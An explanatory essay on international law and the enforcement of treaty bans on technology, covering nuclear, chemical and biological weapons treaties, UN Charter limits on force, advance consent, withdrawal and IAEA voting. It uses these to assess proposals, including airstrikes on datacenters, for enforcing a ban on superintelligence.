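# Enforcing treaty bans on technology: sanctions, military threat and consent in international law

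## What a treaty ban contains and what it leaves to other law

A treaty ban is an agreement in which states bind themselves not to develop, hold or use a named technology. The best-known bans cover weapons of mass destruction: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. These treaties only partly determine how other states may respond when a party (a state that has accepted the treaty as binding) breaks the ban, or when a non-party (a state that never joined) builds the banned technology. The 1945 Charter of the United Nations and older rules on how states may treat one another determine the rest.

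The same question now divides people who worry about artificial intelligence. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who had studied the dangers of advanced AI for some twenty years, argued in TIME for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wanted to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement were assembling the computers for such a run, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

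Critics took the proposal as a call to bomb other countries, and Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky replied that he meant a conventional strike, with the risk that its target would retaliate with nuclear weapons. He still defends the proposal, most recently in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). Other supporters of a ban differ on how far to go. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents a draft treaty whose possible penalties range from sanctions to destroying infrastructure. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against those outside the treaty, and does not mention strikes.

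A reader commenting on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Yudkowsky's article, objected that they knew of no treaty that permits force against a state outside it unless that state attacks first. Yudkowsky largely grants this. He accepts that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it intended to strike a non-signatory. How extraordinary depends on what existing bans contain.

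### The four parts of a treaty ban

A complete treaty ban would have four parts. The prohibition names the technology and what parties may not do with it. Verification covers the declarations and inspections parties use to check on each other. The third part is a finding of breach by a body with the standing to make one, and the fourth is a consequence for the state concerned. The three weapons treaties cover these parts very unevenly.

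| | Nuclear (NPT) | Chemical (CWC) | Biological (BWC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | States without nuclear weapons may not make or acquire them; the recognised nuclear powers may not pass them on | No party may develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons | No party may develop, make or hold biological weapons |
| Verification | Safeguards: declarations and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Declarations to, and inspections by, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | No inspections; parties consult one another about doubts |
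| Finding of breach | No rule in the treaty; the IAEA's board acts under the Agency's own statute | No article directly names who decides; the OPCW's organs have room to do so | No treaty body; a party may complain to the UN Security Council |
| Consequence | None | Suspension of treaty rights; recommended collective measures; referral to the UN | None beyond the complaint |

Penalties are usually the least developed part of a treaty ban. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) has eleven articles, and none of them concerns penalties. Article X allows a party to leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons. The treaty mentions force only in the preamble, where the parties recall their duty under the UN Charter to refrain from it.

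The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, in an article headed *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*. The OPCW's Executive Council can ask a state to fix a problem by a set date. If the state fails to, the Conference of all the parties can restrict or suspend its rights and privileges under the convention until it complies. Where a forbidden activity could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures to the parties, "in conformity with international law". It must bring the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

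Suspension is therefore the only penalty that the Conference can impose by itself. It can only recommend collective measures, and because these must conform with international law, they cannot include anything states were not already free to do. Losing its vote at the Conference may matter little to a government that has decided to keep a chemical arsenal. *The Compliance Provisions*, a study of the convention, notes that the text does not directly settle who determines that a breach has occurred, though the OPCW's organs have enough latitude to decide the point.

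The Biological Weapons Convention has almost no procedures for fact-finding or enforcement. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, counts it as a significant exception to the common practice since the Second World War of writing such procedures into treaties. Negotiators tried to add a verification protocol and gave up in 2001. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, reports that a group meeting in December 2023 got past that impasse, and that techniques such as microbial forensics may now offer capabilities that were unavailable in the 1990s. He still finds a gap between what is technically possible and how member states view verification.

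States write detailed prohibitions but say little about breaking them, partly because most parties were never likely to cheat. Dunworth observes that the vast majority of states pose no security risk to these treaties, and that many joined for reasons that had little to do with the weapons, such as trade, technical help or a reputation for responsibility. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019) likewise find in *Compliance and Enforcement* that outright violations are rare, though deeply damaging when they happen.

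Under what Dunworth calls the rational actor model, states keep a treaty only when it directly serves their interest, so strong penalties are essential. Other scholars stress reputation, concern for the international system and officials' own commitment to the rules. If they are right, help and encouragement do more good than threats. Violations are rare, but both accounts can explain that, so the record doesn't show how much a ban needs a severe penalty clause. The question matters more for a ban on superintelligence than for most bans, because its supporters believe that a single violation could be fatal.

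States can also put economic pressure on those that stay outside a treaty without claiming any authority over them. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade certain chemicals with non-parties, which Revill and colleagues describe as a potent economic incentive. The parties need nobody else's consent for this because they restrict only their own exports. But the treaties offer no basis for bombing a non-party's factory.

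### The Charter rules that fill the gap

No international body has general authority to punish states for breaking treaties. Dunworth explains that states may design whatever enforcement they like for each agreement, as long as it complies with general international law, including its rules on the use of force.

The central rule is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bars members from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter has two exceptions that matter today, force that the Security Council authorises and force in self-defence.

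The Council's powers lie in Chapter VII. The Council first determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may call for provisional measures under Article 40 to keep matters from getting worse. Article 41 covers measures without armed force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. Article 42 allows the Council to use air, sea or land forces if it considers that peaceful measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it need not try sanctions first. Members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. The founders expected states to place troops at the Council's disposal by special agreement, but no state has concluded one. In practice, the Council authorises willing states to act.

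The Security Council can take enforcement action under Chapter VII of the UN Charter only if there is a threat to the peace, whether or not a state has broken a treaty. Such a threat may exist where no treaty applies, and a party's technical breach may not amount to one. The Council can therefore act against a state that never joined a ban. It can also reach activity that is normally a state's domestic business, because Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of domestic affairs, makes an exception for Chapter VII enforcement.

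The veto is the main obstacle to enforcement through the Security Council. A decision under Chapter VII takes nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but it has no such duty under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. This has seriously limited enforcement against nuclear proliferation, and it could cripple enforcement against superintelligence because the leading developers work in the United States and China.

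A state may defend itself without the Council's permission. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The state must report its actions to the Council immediately. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, adds the accepted conditions that the force be necessary and proportionate, and says the state using it must justify it. Building a weapon or a data centre is not on its face an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far the right extends to attacks that have not yet begun.

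States cannot override the Charter's limits on force by writing a broader permission into a new treaty, because Article 103 provides that a member's Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations under any other agreement. If ten countries agreed that any of them may bomb a laboratory that breaks their ban, they would still be bound by Article 2(4) towards each other and towards every state outside the group. Whether a party's advance consent could take a strike on its own territory outside that rule is a harder question, but that argument cannot be used against a non-party, which has not consented. Forming a group also does not give states the Council's powers. Even regional organisations, which the Charter expressly allows, need the Council's authorisation to take enforcement action.

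A state could not escape these limits by leaving the UN. The ban on force and the right of self-defence are also customary law, rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as legally required. Two countries can usually agree to set aside a customary rule between themselves, unless it is a peremptory norm, which no treaty can override. D'Alessandra lists the prohibition of aggression among these norms and writes that when a state breaches it, all other states must not assist the aggression or recognise its results as lawful, and must cooperate by lawful means to end it. If a coalition's enforcement strike amounted to aggression, countries outside the dispute would be legally obliged not to help.

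### Responses from mild to severe

Dunworth describes enforcement measures that range from technical and legal assistance, the mildest, through public shaming to the suspension of privileges and sanctions. Once help and persuasion have failed, states have four kinds of response under general international law.

The mildest measure is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as a visa ban or an end to aid. A government can use it against parties and non-parties to the treaty, even if they have not breached any obligation.

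A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but is excused because it responds to a breach of an obligation by the state it targets. A government might, for example, suspend a trade agreement that it would otherwise have to honour. Countermeasures must not involve force. A non-party that builds the banned technology has not broken the ban, so other states would have to point to some other rule that it had violated.

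Sanctions by the Security Council come next. They bind every UN member, including those that would rather keep trading. The Council can also impose them on a state outside the treaty, because their legal basis is a threat to the peace. Newspapers also use "sanctions" for penalties that individual governments impose, but in law these are retorsion or countermeasures and do not bind other states. Armed force is the most severe measure and needs either the Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence.

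A breach of a treaty ban, by itself, gives the other parties few options. They may apply the treaty's own penalties, take countermeasures and, in serious cases, suspend or end the treaty. The breach may help persuade the UN Security Council that a threat to the peace exists, but it does not replace the Council's decision.

### Lawful, legitimate and effective

People who argue about enforcement often confuse three judgements. An act is lawful if it complies with the rules just described. It is legitimate if there are good moral or political reasons to accept it, including how states reached the decision. It is effective if it stops or slows the forbidden programme. An act can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

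Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, shows how people conflate whether an attack was effective, right or lawful. Yudkowsky cites it as a precedent because Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait, which is a claim about effectiveness. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Israel had decided rightly, but denied that the strike was a precedent for a treaty, because it was unlawful and no treaty had authorised it. They largely agree about the strike itself but differ on whether a precedent has to be effective or lawful.

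Lawyers have had a similar argument about humanitarian intervention, the use of force to stop a government from killing its own people. In 2018 the British government held that such force could be lawful without the Council's approval in exceptional cases, if people were in extreme distress, there was no practicable alternative and the force used was strictly limited. D'Alessandra calls this position an outlier. The prevailing view remains that force on the territory of a state that has not consented needs the Council's authorisation, and she accepts that the result may be tragic. Many states fear that a humanitarian exception would be used as a pretext, and she cites Russia's baseless claim of genocide in Ukraine in 2022. An exception for dangerous technology would invite the same abuse, perhaps more of it, because outsiders can find it harder to judge what happens inside a laboratory or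 a data centre than whether a massacre is under way.

Yudkowsky uses "lawful" differently from lawyers. In his 2026 essay, he contrasts chaotic violence with force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided" and comes from a short list of known sources. These qualities are a reason to think announced enforcement more legitimate than a surprise attack, but they do not make the force lawful under the UN Charter. A coalition could publish its red lines years ahead and still have no right to strike a non-party. The warning might then breach Article 2(4), which prohibits threats of force as well as its use.

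*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to their 2025 book on superintelligence, cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as precedent for a treaty with this kind of enforcement. Iran was a party to the NPT, but that treaty does not permit strikes, and the Security Council had not authorised one. The strike is a precedent for one state using force against a weapons programme, not for enforcement under a treaty. It also did not end the American government's stated concern about the nuclear programme, which was among its reasons for going to war with Iran, alongside Israel, eight months later.

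## Consent and whether a state can agree in advance to be attacked

States cannot use a treaty to give themselves the right to bomb a state that has not joined it, but the parties might try to consent in advance to attacks on their own territory. Suppose a government ratifies a ban that allows the other parties to destroy any forbidden laboratory on its soil, and ten years later a new government builds one. International lawyers disagree about whether the earlier ratification would make a strike on the laboratory lawful.

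### What a state accepts when it joins

A state can consent to four things when it joins a ban: the prohibition itself, inspections, penalties for cheating, and the use of force on its own territory. Consenting to one does not mean consenting to the others. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010), but it had no full inspection agreement with the IAEA in force until 1992. The next year, the IAEA wanted to inspect sites other than the reactor and small reprocessing plant that North Korea had declared open. North Korea responded by giving notice that it would leave the treaty.

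Consent to penalties also needs its own basis. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention accept that they may lose their rights under it, and UN members accept the Security Council's sanctions. UN members have also agreed to the use of force on their own territory when the Council authorises it under Chapter VII. The three main weapons bans do not include any further consent to force.

Lawyers read consent narrowly. A government has to express its consent, and others may not presume it just because the government would have agreed if asked. Permission for foreign airliners to cross a country does not cover planes carrying troops. Likewise, a party that has accepted inspectors has not consented to a raid on the site if it later turns the inspectors away.

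### States that never joined

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how treaties work, sets the basic rule for third states, meaning those outside a treaty. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Under Article 35, a treaty can impose an obligation on a third state only if the parties intend it to and the state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Silence does not count as acceptance, nor do years of friendly cooperation with the treaty's members.

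Many treaties can survive if a few states never join, as the NPT has without India, Israel and Pakistan. *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, groups these three countries with North Korea and argues that neither other states nor the IAEA can question the substance of their nuclear programmes in law. That goes too far, since the Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea, but other states cannot accuse a country of breaching a treaty it never joined.

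A ban on superintelligence would need more complete membership, because a single violation might be fatal. Its supporters could try to persuade every capable state to join, but not by unlawful threats of force, since Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty obtained that way void. They could also turn to the Security Council or argue that the prohibition had become customary law.

### The argument from advance consent

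The case for a clause that permits strikes on the parties themselves rests on four premises:

1. A state's valid consent removes the wrong in an act that would otherwise violate its rights.
2. A state can give this consent years ahead, in a treaty, for events it cannot yet describe.
3. The consent still counts when the force arrives, even if the government of the day objects.
4. No peremptory norm forbids the arrangement.

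The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rule on consent in Article 20 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. An act does not wrong a state that consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent, but it may still wrong other states. Lawyers broadly accept that the rule extends to military operations. In *Use of Force* (2022), a committee of the International Law Association calls it uncontested that consent can provide a legal basis for them, but adds that the conditions need closer study and that states have relied on invitations of doubtful validity.

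The committee's examples include French troops in Mali from 2012 and the American-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq. In both cases, the intervening states claimed to be helping a government against its enemies. An enforcement strike would hit a government's own project against its will, so cases like these offer little support for it.

Peremptory norms are the main legal obstacle. Article 26 of the Commission's articles rules out every excuse for breaching one, including consent. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it, and Article 44 does not allow them to remove the conflicting clause and keep the rest. If a strike clause conflicted with such a norm, the whole treaty could be void, including its ban and its inspections.

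Whether there is a conflict depends partly on the status of Article 2(4), the Charter's ban on force. Green (2011), in *Questioning the Peremptory Status of the Prohibition of the Use of Force*, has doubts that the ban is peremptory but acknowledges that an overwhelming majority of scholars consider it so. Helmersen (2014) points out that a peremptory rule should allow no exceptions by consent or by treaty, yet states appear to make such exceptions to this one repeatedly.

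Lawyers have two main ways of explaining the exceptions. One is that force a state has agreed to falls outside Article 2(4), so there is no breach to excuse and Article 26 does not apply. Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*, defend this view and say it is the most common among scholars.

On the other reading, the use of force is at first sight a breach, but consent justifies it or at least spares the intervening state the legal consequences. This reading works only if the ban on force is not peremptory, or if the peremptory norm covers only the gravest violations, such as aggression. Otherwise, under Article 26, even a government's request for help against rebels would have no legal effect, which almost no lawyer believes.

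Treating consented force as outside Article 2(4) explains the intervention in Mali, but it does not settle cases where the government resists. The Belgian lawyer Olivier Corten, whom Buchan and Tsagourias quote but disagree with, holds that only consent given at the time can take real fighting outside the prohibition. On his view, troops who arrive under an old treaty and meet a hostile government are using force against that state, even though it signed the treaty.

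Giorgio Gaja, who reported to the International Law Commission on the responsibility of international organisations, made a similar distinction in a 2006 United Nations paper. He wrote that a state may consent to a specific intervention but not give another state a general right to "intervene militarily on its own initiative".

Buchan and Tsagourias reply that military action is the same conduct whether the state invited it a day or a decade earlier. This does not address Corten's concern that the government now objects. Their better reply is that the Security Council's power to use force also comes from a treaty, and states that ratified the Charter cannot cancel that power when the Council uses it against them. So in at least one case, a state can consent in advance to force that it later opposes. But the Council is a collective body that decides each case by vote, so its example does not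 show that a state could give the same power to a rival.

### Whether the consent survives a change of mind

Whether a state can revoke its advance consent became a practical question in July 2023, when soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president. ECOWAS, the regional organisation of West African states, gave the new rulers a week to restore him or face possible military intervention. Niger was a member of ECOWAS, and a 1999 protocol allows a council of member states to authorise intervention by a two-thirds majority when an elected government is overthrown. If consent has to be renewed when troops are ready to move, the junta withdrew Niger's consent by calling the threat aggression.

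The South African lawyer Erika de Wet argues that consent does have to be renewed. She says customary law lets a state withdraw its earlier consent to force at any time, and that African states and organisations have applied their treaties accordingly. Buchan and Tsagourias object that consent to a treaty belongs to the state, so a new government inherits it and can withdraw it only through the treaty's own withdrawal procedure. They add that the clause would be pointless if it needed the agreement of the people it was aimed at, because someone who had just seized power would not agree to be removed by force.

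They also rely on the International Court of Justice's 2005 judgment in a dispute between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The Court held that Congo could informally withdraw an informal permission for Ugandan troops, and they infer from this that a state must withdraw treaty consent formally. This inference goes well beyond what the Court decided, because the Court accepted that Congo could end the permission at any time and was not considering a standing right to attack Congo's own government.

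Few cases test whether advance consent is enough. When Senegal sent troops into the Gambia for ECOWAS in January 2017, after President Yahya Jammeh refused to accept his election defeat, it cited an appeal from the winner, Adama Barrow, rather than the members' treaty commitments. In Niger, ECOWAS assembled a standby force but did not invade, and in January 2024 Niger announced that it was leaving the organisation. The Gambian case fits de Wet's view that a fresh invitation is necessary, but also the simpler explanation that one is politically convenient.

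### Cyprus in 1974

The Treaty of Guarantee, which Cyprus, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom signed in 1960, came close to combining a ban with a clause allowing force. Article I forbade Cyprus to join any political or economic union with another state. Under Article IV, as Wikipedia's *Treaty of Guarantee (1960)* summarises it, the other three countries were to act together if someone overturned the settlement. If they could not agree, each could act alone, but only to restore what the treaty had established.

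In July 1974 a Greek-led coup overthrew the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios, and Turkey invaded within days. According to *Cyprus and the Rule of Law* (2024), Turkey believed the treaty entitled it to use armed force.

The first difficulty was that Article IV refers to "action" without mentioning force, and states can act through protests, sanctions or an appeal to the UN. Kareklas (2022), in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, examined UN documents, British parliamentary debates and Foreign Office files to establish whether the treaty gave the guarantors any right to use force. If "action" included an invasion, the clause also had to be compatible with the UN Charter. The Security Council debated the crises of 1964 and 1974 without ruling directly on this compatibility.

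A text on the Turkish Foreign Ministry's website disputes the charge that the Cypriots never truly consented. It argues that a joint committee that included Greek Cypriot representatives negotiated for fifteen months, that the wording changed slightly as a result, and that Makarios himself signed. This is a fair argument that the consent was valid, but it does not show that the consent covered what Turkey did. The coup collapsed within about a week, yet Turkish forces advanced again in August, after talks had failed, and have held the north of the island ever since. An occupation of more than fifty years is hard to describe as restoring the 1960 settlement. The UN General Assembly called for foreign forces to leave, as the United Nations University's *Cyprus (1974)* (2024) recounts.

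The drafters had let each guarantor decide alone when the right arose and what it permitted. Turkey therefore judged the scope of its own right and had an obvious interest in reading it broadly. A technology treaty that let any party strike a suspected laboratory would have the same design.

### The African Union's right to intervene

The African Union (AU), to which nearly all African states belong, chose a narrower design. Article 4(h) of its founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000, establishes "the right of the Union to intervene in a Member State" in grave circumstances, namely war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The AU's Assembly, made up of heads of state and government, must make the decision, so a neighbouring state cannot decide alone to intervene under the article.

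Supporters of humanitarian intervention sometimes cite Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act as evidence that states may use force to stop atrocities without the Security Council's approval. Opinio Juris' *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU's Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI* (2018) rejects the comparison because such interventions lack the target state's consent, whereas AU members accepted the clause when they joined. For the same reason, Article 4(h) cannot be a precedent for striking a state that has not joined a technology ban.

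Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act is a better precedent for force between members, though a contested one. The Act does not require the Security Council authorisation that Article 53(1) of the UN Charter demands of regional organisations. Buchan and Tsagourias say none is needed, because force that a member has accepted by treaty is lawful from the start. Amvane concludes only that the AU could act without prior authorisation in certain circumstances. As Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* explains, the dispute is about whether Article 4(h) creates a new exception to the ban on force. Corten and a co-author doubt that it does.

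Gaja suggested that a regional organisation's power to use force might be compatible with the peremptory norm if that power formed part of the members' political integration. The African Union could meet that condition, but a treaty between the United States and China that covered only AI would be hard to describe as political integration.

The AU threatened to use the clause in December 2015, when its Peace and Security Council told Burundi to accept peacekeepers to protect civilians or face intervention. Burundi's government, which was accused of abuses, refused, and weeks later the AU backed down, deciding that the situation did not warrant sending troops. Those who think intervention requires fresh consent cite this as evidence. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the doubts about intervening were over whether the crisis was grave enough, and that very few states had criticised the threat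 on legal grounds. African leaders have also been slow to extend the power. A 2003 protocol that would widen Article 4(h) was still not in force when Svicevic examined it years later.

A strike clause would therefore have its best chance in court if it named the triggers and the permitted acts and left the decision to a collective body. The target could still object that it had withdrawn its consent.

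### Leaving a ban

A state that regrets its consent can try to leave the treaty. Article X of the NPT allows withdrawal on three months' notice and leaves each party to judge whether its own reasons are good enough. *NPT Withdrawal*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, explains that the notice period was meant to give the Security Council time to deal with any withdrawal that might threaten the peace.

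North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, complaining of a threatening military exercise and biased IAEA inspectors. During talks with the United States, it suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that it would be out the next day. The government reasoned that all but one day of the three-month notice period had already passed in 1993, so one more day was enough (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005).

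Counting the days before a suspension toward the notice period defeats the purpose of notice, because a state could suspend its notice on the last day and withdraw years later with almost no warning. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect but has no rule for suspending one. If North Korea had revoked its notice, it needed to give three months' notice again. That objection became much weaker in April 2003, when three months had passed since the new announcement.

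The other parties to the NPT never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Ford, in the Fletcher Forum, describes how officials at NPT conferences kept the country's name plate behind the chair's desk, because displaying it would have implied that North Korea was still a party and discarding it would have implied that the withdrawal was valid.

A state that withdraws from a treaty remains responsible for what it did as a party. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends future obligations but leaves intact rights and obligations that had already arisen. A 2005 statement published by Scoop applies this to the NPT, saying that a state that leaves without remedying its violations "remains accountable for those violations even after it withdraws". Other states may still demand that it make amends, and may take countermeasures over the earlier breach.

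North Korea could not escape the Security Council's authority by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Acronym Institute published the argument that the Council could still act after the notice period for withdrawal ended, because developing nuclear weapons threatens international peace. The Council later acted on this principle. North Korea had said in January 2003 that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons", according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003), but it tested one in 2006 and another in 2009. The Council imposed sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter after each test.

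A state can escape penalties that depend on membership by withdrawing. A conference cannot suspend the voting rights of a state that has left, and inspectors lose their right of entry if it came with membership. Security Council Resolution 1887 of 2009 addressed part of this problem by urging states to make permanent IAEA safeguards a condition of nuclear supply, but, as Ford stresses, the measure was not binding. Some Iranian politicians have since proposed leaving the NPT.

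Consent to force would be especially easy to lose in this way. Even Buchan and Tsagourias, who reject revocation at will, accept that consent lapses once a state has completed its withdrawal. A government planning a forbidden project could give notice, wait, and begin work as soon as the strike clause stopped applying. The other parties would therefore have a reason to strike during the notice period, while they could still claim a right to do so.

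Drafters could lengthen the notice period or leave out the right to withdraw. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty with no exit clause may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must give at least twelve months' notice. But governments would think harder before joining a ban they could never leave. The draft AI treaty, which has its own withdrawal article, involves the same trade-off.

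### Bans that become customary law

Some lawyers argue that North Korea must still disarm because the duty no longer depends on the NPT. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty rule to bind states outside the treaty once the rule has become custom. Under Article 43, a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duty it has under international law independently of that treaty.

Anyone who claims that a ban has become customary law must prove that states generally follow it and that they do so because they believe the law requires it. RULAC's *Use of force*, from a project that tracks armed conflicts, calls this "a general practice accepted as law". In its 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice looked for extensive and nearly uniform practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affected.

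Treaty membership is limited evidence that a ban also binds non-parties. A party that destroys its stockpile may only be keeping its promise, so its action does not show that it thinks non-parties have the same duty. How non-parties behave and explain their behavior is better evidence. A non-party that keeps objecting while the rule forms can also claim an exemption, unless the rule is peremptory.

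The ban on using chemical weapons probably passes this test, because nearly every state has renounced them and governments accused of using them usually deny it. A ban on possessing nuclear weapons fails it, because the NPT recognises five nuclear powers, India and Pakistan openly built arsenals outside the treaty, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice could not find a comprehensive customary ban even on using the weapons. A ban on superintelligence would start even further from passing, because the states it would affect most are home to the companies trying to build superintelligence. Those states would have to stop development, and treat stopping as a legal duty, before anyone could claim that custom bound other states.

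If the ban were proved to be customary international law, a non-party's project would breach it, and states entitled to invoke that breach could respond with countermeasures as well as retorsion. But the customary rule would not give inspectors a right of entry or supply the non-party's consent to a strike.

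## Who finds a violation and who may authorise force

IAEA inspectors can report that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but they cannot penalise it. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of diplomats from 35 countries, decides whether the evidence amounts to a breach. The Security Council can order sanctions or permit an attack, but it does not have to act on the inspectors' findings.

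### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to correct the non-compliance at once and report it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct it within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off IAEA assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. The Agency may also suspend the state's membership rights. These penalties could hurt a country that relies on the Agency's help but would have little effect on one that has built its own enrichment plants.

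*IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) describes how governments have in practice treated reporting as a choice, although the Statute says that each body "shall" report to the next. In 2003 the United States pressed the IAEA's staff to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran, hoping to force the case to the Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Tehran and wanted to wait. The Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, wrote of "breaches" instead, after his lawyers advised that he could decide whether and when to use "non-compliance". The Board reported Romania and Libya to the Council "for information purposes only", which signalled that it wanted no action, and the Council took none.

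IAEA members have also never agreed on what non-compliance means. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, interprets it as a material breach, the violation of something essential to the agreement's purpose. By his count, the Board had reported six states to the Council by then: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb, so paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement allows the Board to report a state to the Council if the Agency cannot rule out that nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. A state can therefore be reported for shutting inspectors out, without proof that it is building a weapon. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. Carlson thinks a finding of actual diversion requires enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not.

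How much doubt to tolerate is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a seismologist. He imagines an agreement between the United States and China to monitor large AI training runs, in which the two countries would decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. The IAEA's members left both questions open and have argued about them in nearly every case since.

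### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments do more themselves when they suspect a violation. Under Article IX, a party can ask another to resolve a doubt about its compliance, either directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, and the other has ten days to answer. A party can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on another party's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, though it may protect secrets unrelated to the Convention.

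The Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within twelve hours. This makes it hard for the accused state's allies to block an inspection. Yet no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear that inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused state will demand an inspection in return.

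Syria is the best test of the Chemical Weapons Convention's penalties. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, but its government kept using chemical weapons. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team of UN and OPCW investigators to identify who was responsible for such attacks. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017, so in June 2018 the parties to the convention voted to have the OPCW name perpetrators itself. Its investigators concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in 2017.

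The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference of all the parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights. Syria remained bound by the ban but could no longer vote in the Conference or the Executive Council, stand for election to the Council, or hold office in the OPCW's main bodies.

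The parties thus found a way to establish the facts despite a Russian veto, but they could not get around it to impose a penalty heavier than the loss of a vote, which came four years after the attacks.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors whose findings could start such a process. Parties can consult one another under Article V, as they did in 1997 after Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft. The consultations reached no firm conclusion. Article VI allows a complaint to the Security Council, which may investigate. Russia made the first such complaint in October 2022, alleging that the United States and Ukraine were running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for its proposal to set up a commission of inquiry. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the other ten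 members abstained.

Few governments believed the Russian allegation, so the vote may have been sensible. But without an inspectorate, the Council had no independent evidence to consult. It would face the same problem with a well-founded complaint.

### The IAEA's votes on Iran

The Board has twice found Iran in non-compliance, and both times it put off telling the Security Council.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia and China |
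|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance, report deferred | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| 4 February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | In favour |
| 12 June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance, report deferred | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

In 2005 the European governments sought an immediate referral but dropped it to win votes. Under the compromise, the Board would later "address the timing and content of the report". In *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*, Kerr reports that an American official called how it would do so an "open legal question". Twenty years later the Board deferred the report in the same way.

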